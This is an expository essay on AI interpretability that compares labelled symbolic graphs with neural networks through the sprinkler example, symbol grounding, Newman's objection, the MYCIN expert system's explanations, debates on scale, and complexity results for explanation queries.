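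Inference in such a network does not depend on the labels, and some invented numbers show this. Let the year have a dry season and a rainy season of equal length. In the dry season the sprinkler runs on 60 per cent of days and rain falls on 10 per cent. In the rainy season the figures are the other way round. Within a season, rain and sprinkler are independent. Either one alone wets the pavement 90 per cent of the time, both together 99 per cent, and nothing else wets it. Then:

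- P(rain) = 0.35
- P(rain | wet) = 0.55
- P(rain | wet, sprinkler on) = 0.19

If we rename the five variables X1 to X5, with X2 for the sprinkler, X3 for rain and X4 for the wet pavement, the probability that X3 = 1 still goes from 0.35 to 0.55 to 0.19. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how both affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. With random strings for names, the model has the same content but looks far less interpretable.

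Wentworth accepts that a causal model doesn't have to connect its variables to the world, but he argues that interpretability is about exactly that connection. When researchers study an image-recognition network, a typical success would be to find a neuron that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else. The matching task for a Bayesian network is to take a node, ignore its label and find out what it tracks. A node labeled "tree" may not track trees, and Wentworth holds that checking this is no easier or harder than checking a neuron. He even considers it lucky that neural networks have no labels, because this makes our ignorance obvious.

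### Telling the sprinkler from the rain

Erasing the names from the sprinkler network does not make all five nodes alike. X1 is the only one with no arrow coming in, X4 the only one with two arrows coming in, and X5 the only one with no arrow going out. X2 and X3 are another matter. Exchange them, and every arrow still runs between the same places as before:

```
              X1                           X1
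            /    \                       /    \
           v      v                     v      v
          X2      X3                   X3      X2
           \      /                     \      /
            v    v                       v    v
              X4                           X4
              |                            |
              v                            v
              X5                           X5
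```

Mathematicians call such an exchange an automorphism, a rearrangement that leaves the graph unchanged. A reader cannot tell from the arrows alone which node is the sprinkler.

Probabilities can help tell the rain node from the sprinkler node, but the ones above do not. The sprinkler runs mostly in one season and the rain falls mostly in the other, but this doesn't distinguish them because the seasons have lost their names too. If we swap X2 with X3 and also swap the two values of X1, all eleven numbers in the model stay the same. The symmetry would break if rain alone wet the pavement 95 per cent of the time and the sprinkler alone only 80 per cent. A reader who knows that rain covers a pavement more evenly than a sprinkler could then guess which node is which, but that knowledge comes from the reader's experience, not from the tables.

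Adding facts has a similar effect. A sixth node with an arrow only to X2 would distinguish X2 from X3. Readers could then name X2 if they knew that the new node stood for a ban on garden watering, but otherwise they would have another unnamed node to identify.

Turning on the sprinkler works better. If the variables get their values from sensors, someone can run the sprinkler on a dry day and see whether X2 or X3 changes. This tests the connection between a symbol and the world by intervention, and it doesn't require names. Researchers test a supposed tree neuron in much the same way, by showing the network pictures with and without trees. To this extent, Wentworth's comparison is fair.

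### Symbols and the things they stand for

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the missing connection its usual name, grounding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown symbols, so the search never reaches a meaning. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very hard, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it because they can draw on a language they already know and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks learning it as a first language this way would be impossible, and he compares a purely symbolic program to the first-language learner. The program's symbols have meaning for us, as the words in a book do, but that meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

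Harnad's remedy combines symbols and neural networks, which are often treated as rivals. A system that has learned from experience to pick out horses and, separately, stripes can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees, because the new symbol inherits the grounding of the old ones. Harnad suggests that a neural network is a natural candidate for learning to link the elementary names to sensory input. On this view, learned weights connect symbols to the world, and the system combines those symbols to form new categories.

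Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how widely the grounding problem applies. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI, but built on an earlier argument that John Searle had aimed at neural networks as well. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions he does not understand. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), several authors extend the grounding problem to other kinds of representation. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it to text, arguing that words without experience are just more symbols. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it starts from a symbol system designed in advance, and mentions a paper by Luc Steels whose title declares the problem solved.

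Much of this debate concerns whether symbols can mean anything to the machine itself, but transparency doesn't require that. A railway timetable gets its meaning entirely from people, yet it is clear to a passenger, provided that the trains run as printed. Similarly, the names in a knowledge graph can inform a reader as long as the system uses each symbol in a way that agrees with what the reader takes its name to mean. Harnad's argument gives a reason to check that agreement, since nothing in the manipulation of symbols enforces it.

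### What structure alone can fix

If a graph's nodes had no names, their connections might not be enough to show what they stood for, however many edges the graph had. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had held that we know only the structure of the physical world and not the nature of the things in it. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that any collection with the right number of things can be arranged to have a given structure.

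To prove this, we can pair each of five coins with a different node of the sprinkler graph and define a relation R that holds from one coin to another whenever an arrow runs from the first coin's node to the second's. Under R, the coins have exactly the structure of the sprinkler graph. There are 5! = 120 ways to pair coins with nodes, but they yield only 60 different relations, because swapping the coins paired with the sprinkler and the rain leaves R unchanged. The statement "some relation among these things has this structure" is therefore true of any five objects and gives no information about them beyond their number.

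A natural objection is that R is artificial, while causing something to get wet is a real relation. Newman thought this objection would have to rely on a distinction between important and trivial relations, which he considered much harder to maintain. R can be chosen freely, like the unrestricted alignment maps in the previous section, which could match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

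If the numerals in Yudkowsky's Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen were scrambled, nobody could recover the numbers from that fact alone. A complete table of sums would have enough structure to identify them, provided the reader knew that Plus-Of meant addition. Zero is the only number that leaves every other number unchanged when added to it, one is the only other number that is never the sum of two non-zero numbers, two is one plus one, and so on. Without the name Plus-Of, the table would fit the multiplication of 1, 2, 4, 8 and the later powers of two just as well, and the fact about seven and six could equally be 128 × 64 = 8,192.

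Philosophers still disagree about how much Newman proved. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations with a certain structure exist, which tells us only how many objects there are, as Newman argued. On the second, we know the structure of the particular relations between the objects, which is far from trivial, though it leaves open which objects they are. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, likewise argues that Newman never shows that structural knowledge is uninformative.

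How much a reader can learn from a knowledge graph depends a good deal on which names are replaced. If only the place names are replaced, and "flight" and "country" remain, the reader can still tell that two places in the same country have a flight between them and that one of them also has a flight abroad. If the relation names are replaced too, the graph could equally well describe the family loans.

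### Recovering names from a reference graph

Deleted names can sometimes be recovered. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, set out to show that removing names from a social network does not protect its members. They tried to identify the people in a graph of 224,000 Twitter users and who followed whom, with the names removed, using a named graph of 3.3 million users of the photo-sharing site Flickr as a reference. They started with 150 pairs of accounts, called seeds, where they knew both accounts belonged to the same person. An algorithm then extended the matching using only the pattern of links.

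The method is easiest to follow with airports. Suppose we have a named route map and a nameless copy of another airline's map, and we know that n7 is Santiago and n12 is Arica. On the named map both cities have flights to Iquique, a smaller Chilean city. On the nameless map, both n7 and n12 have flights to n3 and to n9. The algorithm counts the matched neighbours that each candidate shares with Iquique, and divides by the square root of the candidate's number of links so that big hubs do not win every time. If n3 has 4 incoming routes and n9 has 25, their scores are:

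n3: 2/√4 = 1.0    n9: 2/√25 = 0.4

The algorithm does the same for outgoing routes and adds the two scores. It accepts the best candidate only if its score is clearly higher than the second best and a reverse search, from n3 back to the named map, also leads to Iquique. Iquique then counts as a matched neighbour in the search for the next airport. The algorithm also revisits earlier matches, because it makes more mistakes at the start, when it has few matches to work from.

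Narayanan and Shmatikov scored the results on about 27,000 people whose accounts on the two sites they could link by name or username, giving more weight to people with more connections. The algorithm identified 30.8 per cent correctly and 12.1 per cent wrongly, and left 57 per cent unidentified. About seven in ten of the matches it made among these people were right, even though fewer than 15 per cent of these people's relationships appeared in both networks. In 41 per cent of the wrong matches, the algorithm chose someone directly linked to the right person. According to *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016), this was the first algorithm to re-identify people in social networks on a large scale.

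In trials on a pair of overlapping networks with more than 100,000 members each, the matching died out after a few dozen correct identifications at most if it started with too few seeds, and spread through the network if it started with enough. The change came somewhere between about 15 and 45 seeds, although Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that the threshold depends heavily on the graph. The matching also depended on the network being irregular. One proposed defence would alter a network until every member had several exact structural doubles, like the sprinkler and the rain, but Narayanan and Shmatikov considered this demand too strong to be realistic for real social networks.

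Yudkowsky's remark therefore holds for HAPPINESS and its single link but not for every graph. If someone stripped the place names from a large knowledge graph, a person with Wikidata and a few known places could probably restore many of them. Newman's objection still holds, because the researchers knew that links on both sites meant social ties, and they had a second graph with names on it. The names came from Flickr, not from the structure of Twitter. Researchers have no such reference for a graph whose concepts a learning program has just invented, or for the hidden units of a newly trained network, unless they find something to compare them with.

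### Four replies to Wentworth

One objection from readers of Wentworth's essay is that labels are part of a model's content because they come with the data. A column of rainfall figures comes from a rain gauge, so a model of that column is a model of rain, whatever the programmer names it. This is true of measured variables, but it applies to neural networks too. In the toy flight network, the input units got their meanings from the data, and only the hidden units had no corresponding data column. Hidden variables that a learning program adds to a Bayesian network also lack one. The objection therefore favours models in which every node represents something people observe or define, as is usually true of hand-built graphs.

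Another objection is that engineers connect the symbols to the inputs and can explain how they did it. The season may come from a calendar, and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. An inspector can still trace the sprinkler node to the valve if the node is renamed G0034. This seems to me the strongest objection to the claim that a node and a neuron need the same checking, because the designer has left a short path from the node to its input, while researchers have to find a neuron's connection to its inputs by experiment. A neural network with the same sensor might learn to override the sensor's signal when other inputs suggest a fault. That could make the network's answers more reliable, but it would also make it harder to say what any internal value stands for.

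Wentworth answered that variables in ordinary programs often stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind. The discussion then turned to an imaginary program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. One critic considered it interpretable, since anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail on bare trees in winter. Wentworth considered it uninterpretable as a tree detector, because the interpretation "tree" is wrong. Both descriptions are accurate. The label is misleading, and someone who saw only the label would trust the program too much. A reader can discover the problem from the code without testing the program on any pictures.

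The green-pixel case also supports a more general objection, that following a system's steps and grounding its symbols are different goods. With the flight graph in code, an auditor can still confirm that three facts match the rule and that n1 – r3 – n2 follows. What the auditor cannot do is check whether n1 – r2 – n3 is true, because that requires knowing that it places Arica in Chile. Wentworth reaches the conclusion that the two kinds of system are equally interpretable only by reserving the word for the second good. Anyone who also values the first can reasonably prefer three facts and a rule to the 150 weights behind one score in the toy network, names or no names. (Steven Byrnes, replying to Wentworth, made a related point about the sheer number of unlabelled parts.)

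The remaining objection is that someone who builds a Bayesian network and runs a standard inference program on it knows the reasoning procedure from the start. If researchers took a neural network apart and found that it was carrying out a known method of inference on a large Bayesian network, they would count this as great progress, even if most of the nodes still had no names. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it, while noting that the two networks themselves, apart from any inference program, are both circuits of connected parts. But a system that answers questions includes the program. Its designers chose the method that moved X3 from 0.55 to 0.19, and anyone can repeat the calculation on paper. Researchers who take a neural network apart have to search for its procedure, and may find many that fit equally well.

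## What does a complete record of rule steps leave unexplained?

A person can read all of a system's rules, repeat every step of its reasoning and still not understand why the rules are as they are. This happened with MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. The researchers worked out MYCIN's rules, about 400 of them, with medical experts, and the program recorded how it used them.

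William Clancey (1979) wrote GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Clancey and Letsinger write in *NEOMYCIN* that the rules seemed suitable because formal evaluations had found a high level of expertise in them and MYCIN could already explain its reasoning. But Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that he was completely surprised by how little those explanations could help a student.

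### How MYCIN reported its reasoning

One of MYCIN's rules, number 543, concerns patients on steroids:

*IF the infection is meningitis, and only circumstantial evidence is available, and the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, THEN the organism causing it may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1).*

Meningitis here means an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and corticosteroids are anti-inflammatory drugs. Evidence is circumstantial when no laboratory culture has shown an organism. The number after each organism measures how strongly the rule supports that organism if all four conditions definitely hold, where 1 means certain.

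MYCIN used such rules by backward chaining, which starts from a question and works back to the facts that would answer it. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, draws the rules as a network of goals, hypotheses and rules. In simplified form, the part around rule 543 looks like this:

```
Goal                What is causing the infection?
                                 |
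Hypothesis                    E. coli
                                 |
Rule                          Rule 543
                         /       |        \
Hypotheses     meningitis    bacterial    steroids
                   |             |            |
Goals            What        What kind of   Is the patient
              infection?     meningitis?    on steroids?
```

MYCIN starts with the top-level goal and tries the rules whose conclusions concern it. Rule 543 applies only if the infection is meningitis, so MYCIN sets the more general goal of finding out what infection the patient has and tries every rule relevant to that goal. It deals with the rule's other conditions in turn. For each new goal, it either applies more rules or asks the doctor.

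Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe MYCIN's record as a tree of goals. Each goal had under it the rules that MYCIN had tried, whether they succeeded and, if not, why they failed. If a rule's condition raised a new goal, that goal went below the rule. Users could type WHY to move up the tree from a question to the goal it served, or HOW to move down from a conclusion to its grounds.

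In one consultation MYCIN asked whether a patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY three times and received three rules:

- Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543: the first three conditions already held, so only the one about corticosteroids remained.

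The user then answered no, and MYCIN concluded, without asking about steroids directly, that the patient had not received them. When the user later asked how it had reached that conclusion, MYCIN cited rule 395 and the question about the compromised host.

These replies faithfully reported the steps MYCIN had taken. The design assumed, as Scott and colleagues openly state, that printing a rule is enough explanation if the rule adequately shows why the program took an action. GUIDON was a hard test of that assumption because students want to learn how to solve the next case themselves.

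### Why these organisms, and why in this order?

Rule 543 does not explain why steroid use is evidence for these three organisms. Clancey explains that steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN contained no record of this and could apply the rule correctly without one. The certainties are also hard to interpret. In rules about causes, they generally combined a judgement of how probable a cause was with a judgement of how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment. A reader cannot tell how much of the figure 0.4 reflects how common E. coli is in such patients and how much reflects the danger of missing it.

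A trace records that MYCIN used rule 543, but it doesn't provide a justification, which is a reason to believe the rule. A trace can be accurate even when the rule is bad, and doctors may have excellent grounds for a rule that the program never used. Intervention tests check only the trace, so they can confirm that MYCIN used rule 543, but they give no reason to think that steroids matter in real patients.

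Students also need to know why a doctor considers one thing before another. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, because the person who wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. That person was following a sensible plan of moving from general diseases to more specific ones, but nobody had written the plan down, so MYCIN could not include it in its explanations.

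The order of the rules themselves was unplanned, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal by number, and the numbers reflected only when somebody had entered them. Clancey calls this order fixed "but completely arbitrary". Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and rule 543 concerns steroids, so MYCIN considered alcoholism first, for no medical reason. In one consultation, MYCIN asked about alcohol and about removal of the spleen, which both bore on the same organism, with three other questions in between. A student could easily search for a method in this sequence, and the trace does not show which parts of the order are planned and which are accidental.

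Rule 535 also shows how much the order of conditions can matter. Its first three conditions are the same as those of rule 543. The last two are that the patient is over 17 and that the patient is an alcoholic. The conclusion is that the organism may be Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2). The age condition is there only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. If the last two conditions were swapped, the rule would still reach the same conclusions, but MYCIN would ask that question about children. A test of faithfulness that compares only conclusions cannot detect this difference.

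In other rules a patient's age is evidence, but GUIDON could fail to recognise it. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session in which a student suggested the organism Neisseria meningitidis and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the patient's age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule that linked ages between 15 and 55 with Neisseria. MYCIN had not applied the rule because some of the other conditions were still unknown, and nothing in the rule marked age as the condition that supported the conclusion, so GUIDON could not recognise that the student's suggestion was reasonable. An age condition has the same form in a rule whether it serves as evidence or as a filter.

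### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds.

| Kind of knowledge | The question it answers | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How do these facts and diseases relate to others? | Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and E. coli belongs to a group of bacteria called gram-negative rods |
| Strategic | Why consider this now? | Doctors look for factors that widen the range of possible causes, and a compromised host may have an unusual one |
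| Support | Why believe the rule? | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria already in the body can cause an infection |

Nothing in MYCIN stated that E. coli is a bacterium. Clancey compares its rules to a network of unlabeled links, since a rule could connect two facts but could not record whether one was a cause, a part or a subtype of the other. A knowledge graph can supply much of this missing information because its relations have names, so a single triple can record that E. coli is a bacterium.

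Support for a rule, meaning the reason it is correct, is harder to supply. One of MYCIN's simplest rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls knowing what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. Doctors who know this also know when to break the rule, such as when tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection may kill the child. The trace of a consultation includes the rule but not the reason for it, so it doesn't help a doctor make that decision.

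Knowing the reasons behind rules also helps when circumstances change. Patients with meningitis caused by the organism Coccidioides had usually come into contact with it in the San Joaquin Valley. But unusual winds once carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, where people who had not been to the valley developed the disease. Clancey uses the case to show that a doctor who understands how the disease spreads can explain an event that, in effect, breaks all the rules.

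A justification has no natural end point. The one for the tetracycline rule could go on to how the drug binds to bone, and then to the theory of chemical bonds. An explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, so how far it must go depends on the audience. Clancey also couldn't get the missing steps just by asking the doctors. They often could not explain rules they believed and followed, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

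Some explanations that doctors learn are false. Medical students long learned that bacterial meningitis lowers glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord because the bacteria "eat" it. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the useful rule that low glucose suggests bacterial meningitis.

### Writing the strategy down

Clancey and Letsinger reorganised and extended MYCIN's knowledge in a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the method of diagnosis separate from the medical facts. They based the method on how Tim Beckett, a doctor known at Stanford as a good teacher, described in general terms how to think about a case. They wrote the method as metarules, which are rules about what to consider next. For example, if two diseases under consideration differ in some feature, such as how widely each affects the body, one metarule directs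 the program to ask a question that tells them apart. Because the metarules contained no medical terms, NEOMYCIN could use the same ones for every disease it covered.

This changed what users got when they typed WHY. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives several examples. When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had a fever, it explained that it was trying to decide whether the patient had an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. When it asked about recent hospital stays, it explained that it was rounding out the diagnosis by looking generally into the patient's medical history. Typing WHY again produced broader aims, such as thoroughly considering any new finding. MYCIN would have cited a rule about particular organisms, and the student would have had to guess the aim.

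MYCIN's authors had built the principle that circumstantial evidence still counts for something when laboratory evidence is available into 40 pairs of rules, without stating it anywhere. NEOMYCIN, the redesigned system, had separate rules for weighing evidence. It also recorded the relation between age and alcoholism as a fact about the world, where MYCIN had left it implicit in the order of conditions. In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, because its questions were more focused. For the redesign, Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules were for, and such help is available only while the authors can be found and still remember.

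Hasling and colleagues found that people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate NEOMYCIN's explanations of strategy. The program also could not explain why its metarules came in a particular order or what justified them. Clancey applied to NEOMYCIN the same criticism that had exposed the gaps in MYCIN and concluded, "There is apparently no end to this criticism." The redesign was still an improvement, because knowing why the program asks about fever is more useful to a medical student than knowing why the metarules come in a particular order.

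### Keeping the reasons for a rule

NEOMYCIN concentrated on structure and strategy. William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on support, using a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such programs to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the reasons for the steps when writing the program, but the program does not need them to run.

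Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* gives an example from an earlier version of the digitalis program. When a patient had too much calcium in the blood, the program reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. It could not explain that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over the heart's rhythm, which can be dangerous. Its explanations also included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list of reasons, which a doctor might find more confusing than helpful.

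Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the digitalis program itself. It started from medical facts, including the effect of calcium on the heart, and from general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient makes its harmful effects worse. It recorded how it derived each part of the program from these facts and principles. When a doctor asked why the program was reducing a dose, XPLAIN could follow that record back to the principle and the fact about calcium. Because the explanations come from this record, programmers cannot change the code and forget to update a separately written explanation.

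But XPLAIN's facts and principles came from people, so it could show that the program followed from them but not that they were true. It also did not address another problem that Swartout had noticed in trials with medical students and fellows. One user of the earlier program did not know how to answer its question about whether a patient's kidney function was stable, because the kidneys were working abnormally but no worse than before. This user could not have learned what "stable" meant from a complete record of rules and reasons.

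Clancey came to doubt that a justification could be objective in the way that researchers had assumed in the original work on MYCIN. In 1983, a rule's causal and social background had seemed to document why the rule was correct. Ten years later, Clancey preferred to call this background a design rationale, an account of why people adopted a rule or model, including what was wrong with the one it replaced. People can give any number of rationales for or against the same rule as circumstances change. For example, the case for the tetracycline rule is strong only while other suitable antibiotics are available.

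Better engineering can therefore preserve the reasons a system's designers had, if they wrote them down, and replace an arbitrary order of questions with a deliberate one. Showing that those reasons were good requires evidence from outside the system, which in MYCIN's case means evidence from patients.

Clancey also came to think that no system is a "glass box" in itself, because people's ability to understand it depends on how its design fits their working practices. In hindsight, Clancey would have first shown medical students cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenged them to find new cases in the clinic that it got wrong and to explain why. MYCIN's trace would suit that exercise, since students could use it to find the rule that caused the error and then work out for themselves what is wrong with the rule.

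## Can people still follow a symbolic graph when it is large?

MYCIN had about 400 rules, few enough for a student to read in an afternoon. Many graphs are thousands of times larger, and nobody reads them from end to end. But neural networks have grown too, so a graph should be compared with a network that does the same job. Comparing a graph of five facts about Chile with a large language model would be unfair.

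The toy flight network has 10,050 weights for 100 cities. A graph can do the same job with 100 facts, each placing a city in its country, and one rule that compares the countries. The graph is about a hundred times smaller, and anyone with an atlas can check its facts. It is less clear whether a graph would keep this advantage on larger tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs or answering questions about everyday life.

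### The same task with fewer parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the issue of size in response to Wentworth's claim that graphs without labels are no easier to interpret than neural networks. Byrnes finds it plausible that another method, such as a probabilistic program, usually needs fewer unlabelled parts than a neural network to do the same task, perhaps far fewer. A program with 5 parts is obviously easier to interpret than a network with 5,000. But if the program has a trillion parts and the network has a quadrillion, people can read neither, so it would be misleading to recommend either as the interpretable choice, even though the program may literally be easier to interpret.

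Labels would be of limited help in a large graph, because reading them takes time. Someone who spends ten seconds on each part, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, can get through 5,000 parts in two days but would need almost 1,400 years for a billion, even if every part had a clear and accurate description.

Byrnes returned to the argument in a 2024 exchange with Johannes Mayer, who hoped to build an intelligent system from code that people understand. The system would then learn its own model of the world. Mayer's example was modular arithmetic, where nine plus five is two, as on a clock. A neural network may do this with Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. If a programmer copied that method into ordinary code, the result would still be harder to understand than the obvious program, which adds the numbers and takes the remainder. The difficulty therefore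 comes partly from the method, and not only from the lack of names.

Byrnes replied that the obvious program has no unlabelled parts, which makes it a poor guide to systems that do difficult things in the real world. For a more realistic comparison, Byrnes proposed an image classifier with 100 million weights and another made of 5 million lines of code with a million meaningless variable names, and would expect the code to be easier to understand, though not hugely so. Mayer answered that people can also prove things about code more easily, and can automatically rewrite it into a clearer form that does the same thing. Byrnes thought the rewriting would only turn something "even more inscrutable" into something inscrutable, because a program that recognises tens of thousands of kinds of object has to reflect the complexity of the visual world.

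These numbers are guesses, since nobody has built the two classifiers. But people do work successfully with large symbolic systems. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples or descriptions, pointed to the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. The researchers considered such systems far more interpretable than learned neural models, even though each is too complex for one person to understand completely. For example, an engineer who sees a misplaced shadow can check the lighting code and ignore the sound code.

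The counterexamples refute a slogan from the same debate, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes agreed that the slogan was an exaggeration, and would have said instead that such a model is too simple for artificial general intelligence. But people wrote the systems in the counterexamples and divided them into modules as they went, which leaves open the harder question of whether learned programs would also be readable. Supporters of program synthesis expect that they would, since people design the set of programs that the computer may choose from. Byrnes accepts this for a small program that models handwritten characters, but doubts that a model of the whole world would keep a readable structure or that anyone could find names for all its parts. Such a model would have to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to which technique might solve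 a mathematical problem.

### Does a good predictor have to be complex?

People who doubt that powerful systems can be readable sometimes cite a theorem that Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* It concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. Such a program learns a sequence if, from some point onwards, all its guesses are right. The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence or program. The sequence 101010… has low complexity because a very short program can print it forever, whereas a million random digits usually require a program about a million digits long.

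The proof begins with a way to make any predictor get every digit wrong. At each step, we write down the opposite of the digit it predicts, then show it the result before it predicts the next one. Suppose a predictor first predicts 0 and after that always predicts that the last digit will repeat. We write 1, so it predicts 1 next. We then write 0, and so on, which produces the sequence 101010…. A predictor that always predicts that the digits will alternate fails in the same way on 1111….

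To produce the sequence that defeats a predictor p, a program needs only p itself and a short instruction to write the opposite of each guess. If c is the length of that instruction, the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. Now suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. It can't learn the one built to defeat it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. Therefore:

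n < K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c,  and so  K(p) > n − c

Legg shows that a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity, n, must itself be about that complex. He also shows that it need be only slightly more complex than n.

This limit applies to learning *all* the sequences up to some level. Many complex sequences are easy to predict. If a million random digits are followed by nothing but zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will be right every time after the first million. The hard sequences are also very unusual. Legg proves that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth digit, beyond some point. Almost anything an engineer would want to predict should meet this condition.

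The short program does this by brute force. Given n digits, it runs every program up to n digits long, each for 2^(n+1) steps, and follows the first one whose output matches those digits. For 20 digits, that can take more than four trillion steps. A practical predictor may therefore have to store a lot of information that Legg's short program would recompute each time, but the theorem doesn't show how much.

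The theorem applies to both graphs and networks, and complexity here means length, not disorder. An encyclopedia is far too long to remember, but its organization lets readers go straight to the article they need, while a table of random numbers of the same length has no organization to help them. So the theorem does not rule out a large system with a clear structure, but it does not show that one can be built either.

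Legg also shows that in any consistent formal system rich enough to state such claims, there is a level of complexity beyond which no one can prove that a particular program learns all sequences up to that level, even when it does. He estimates that this level would be on the order of 1,000. Someone could have the complete text of such a program, with every line explained, and still be unable to prove that it learns all those sequences. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

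### Asking a computer about the model

People don't have to read all of a large model if a computer can answer their questions about it. Suppose a decision tree, which reaches each answer through a series of tests, imitated GPT-3, an early large language model. A person could trace any output back through the tree but might still be unable to predict what the tree would do in a new situation without running it. Participants in the debate over Wentworth's essay disagreed about whether being able to trace outputs would count as success. That depends on what people want to know about the model, and some questions are much harder to answer than others.

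Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made this precise. For a given question, they call one class of models more interpretable than another if the question belongs to a lower class of computational difficulty. A made-up bank can illustrate their questions. It gives an applicant 3 points for a recent delinquency, 2 for a short credit history, 2 for high debt and 1 for a recent change of address, and refuses anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant who has everything except the change of address has 7 points, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant might ask:

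- *What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?* Without the delinquency the score would be 4, so one change is enough.
- *What is the smallest sufficient reason?* This is the smallest set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees a refusal, whatever the others are. The delinquency and the short history will do, because they already make 5 points and no single characteristic does.
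- *Is a proposed reason sufficient?* "Short history and high debt" is not, because it makes only 4 points.
- *How many of the possible applicants who share certain characteristics would the bank refuse?* With a delinquency, there are eight combinations of the other three characteristics, and the bank refuses six of them.

With four characteristics, anyone can answer these questions on paper. Barceló and colleagues worked out how the difficulty grows with the size of the model, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

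| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem in P can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a computer can usually handle large models. If a problem is NP-complete, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method always finds one within such a limit. A coNP-complete problem is similar, except that a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and most theorists believe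 they are harder still.

Decision diagrams do better than neural networks on all four questions, assuming, as most theorists do, that these complexity classes really differ. This supports the common view that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. Trees and linear models like the bank's each do better on one question, so this doesn't rank one above the other. To find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model, a computer can rank the characteristics by how strongly they favour the decision and take them from the top until they are enough. No such shortcut is known for trees, and the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary ones. Counting is easy in a tree but hard in a linear model, although a computer can quickly approximate the count well for a linear model. Under standard assumptions, it can't do the same for a neural network.

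Depth may also matter. Barceló and colleagues compared networks with different numbers of layers on a finer scale of difficulty, limiting the number of digits in each weight. If the levels on that scale are distinct, as many researchers assume, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic, again for trees, linear models and neural networks.

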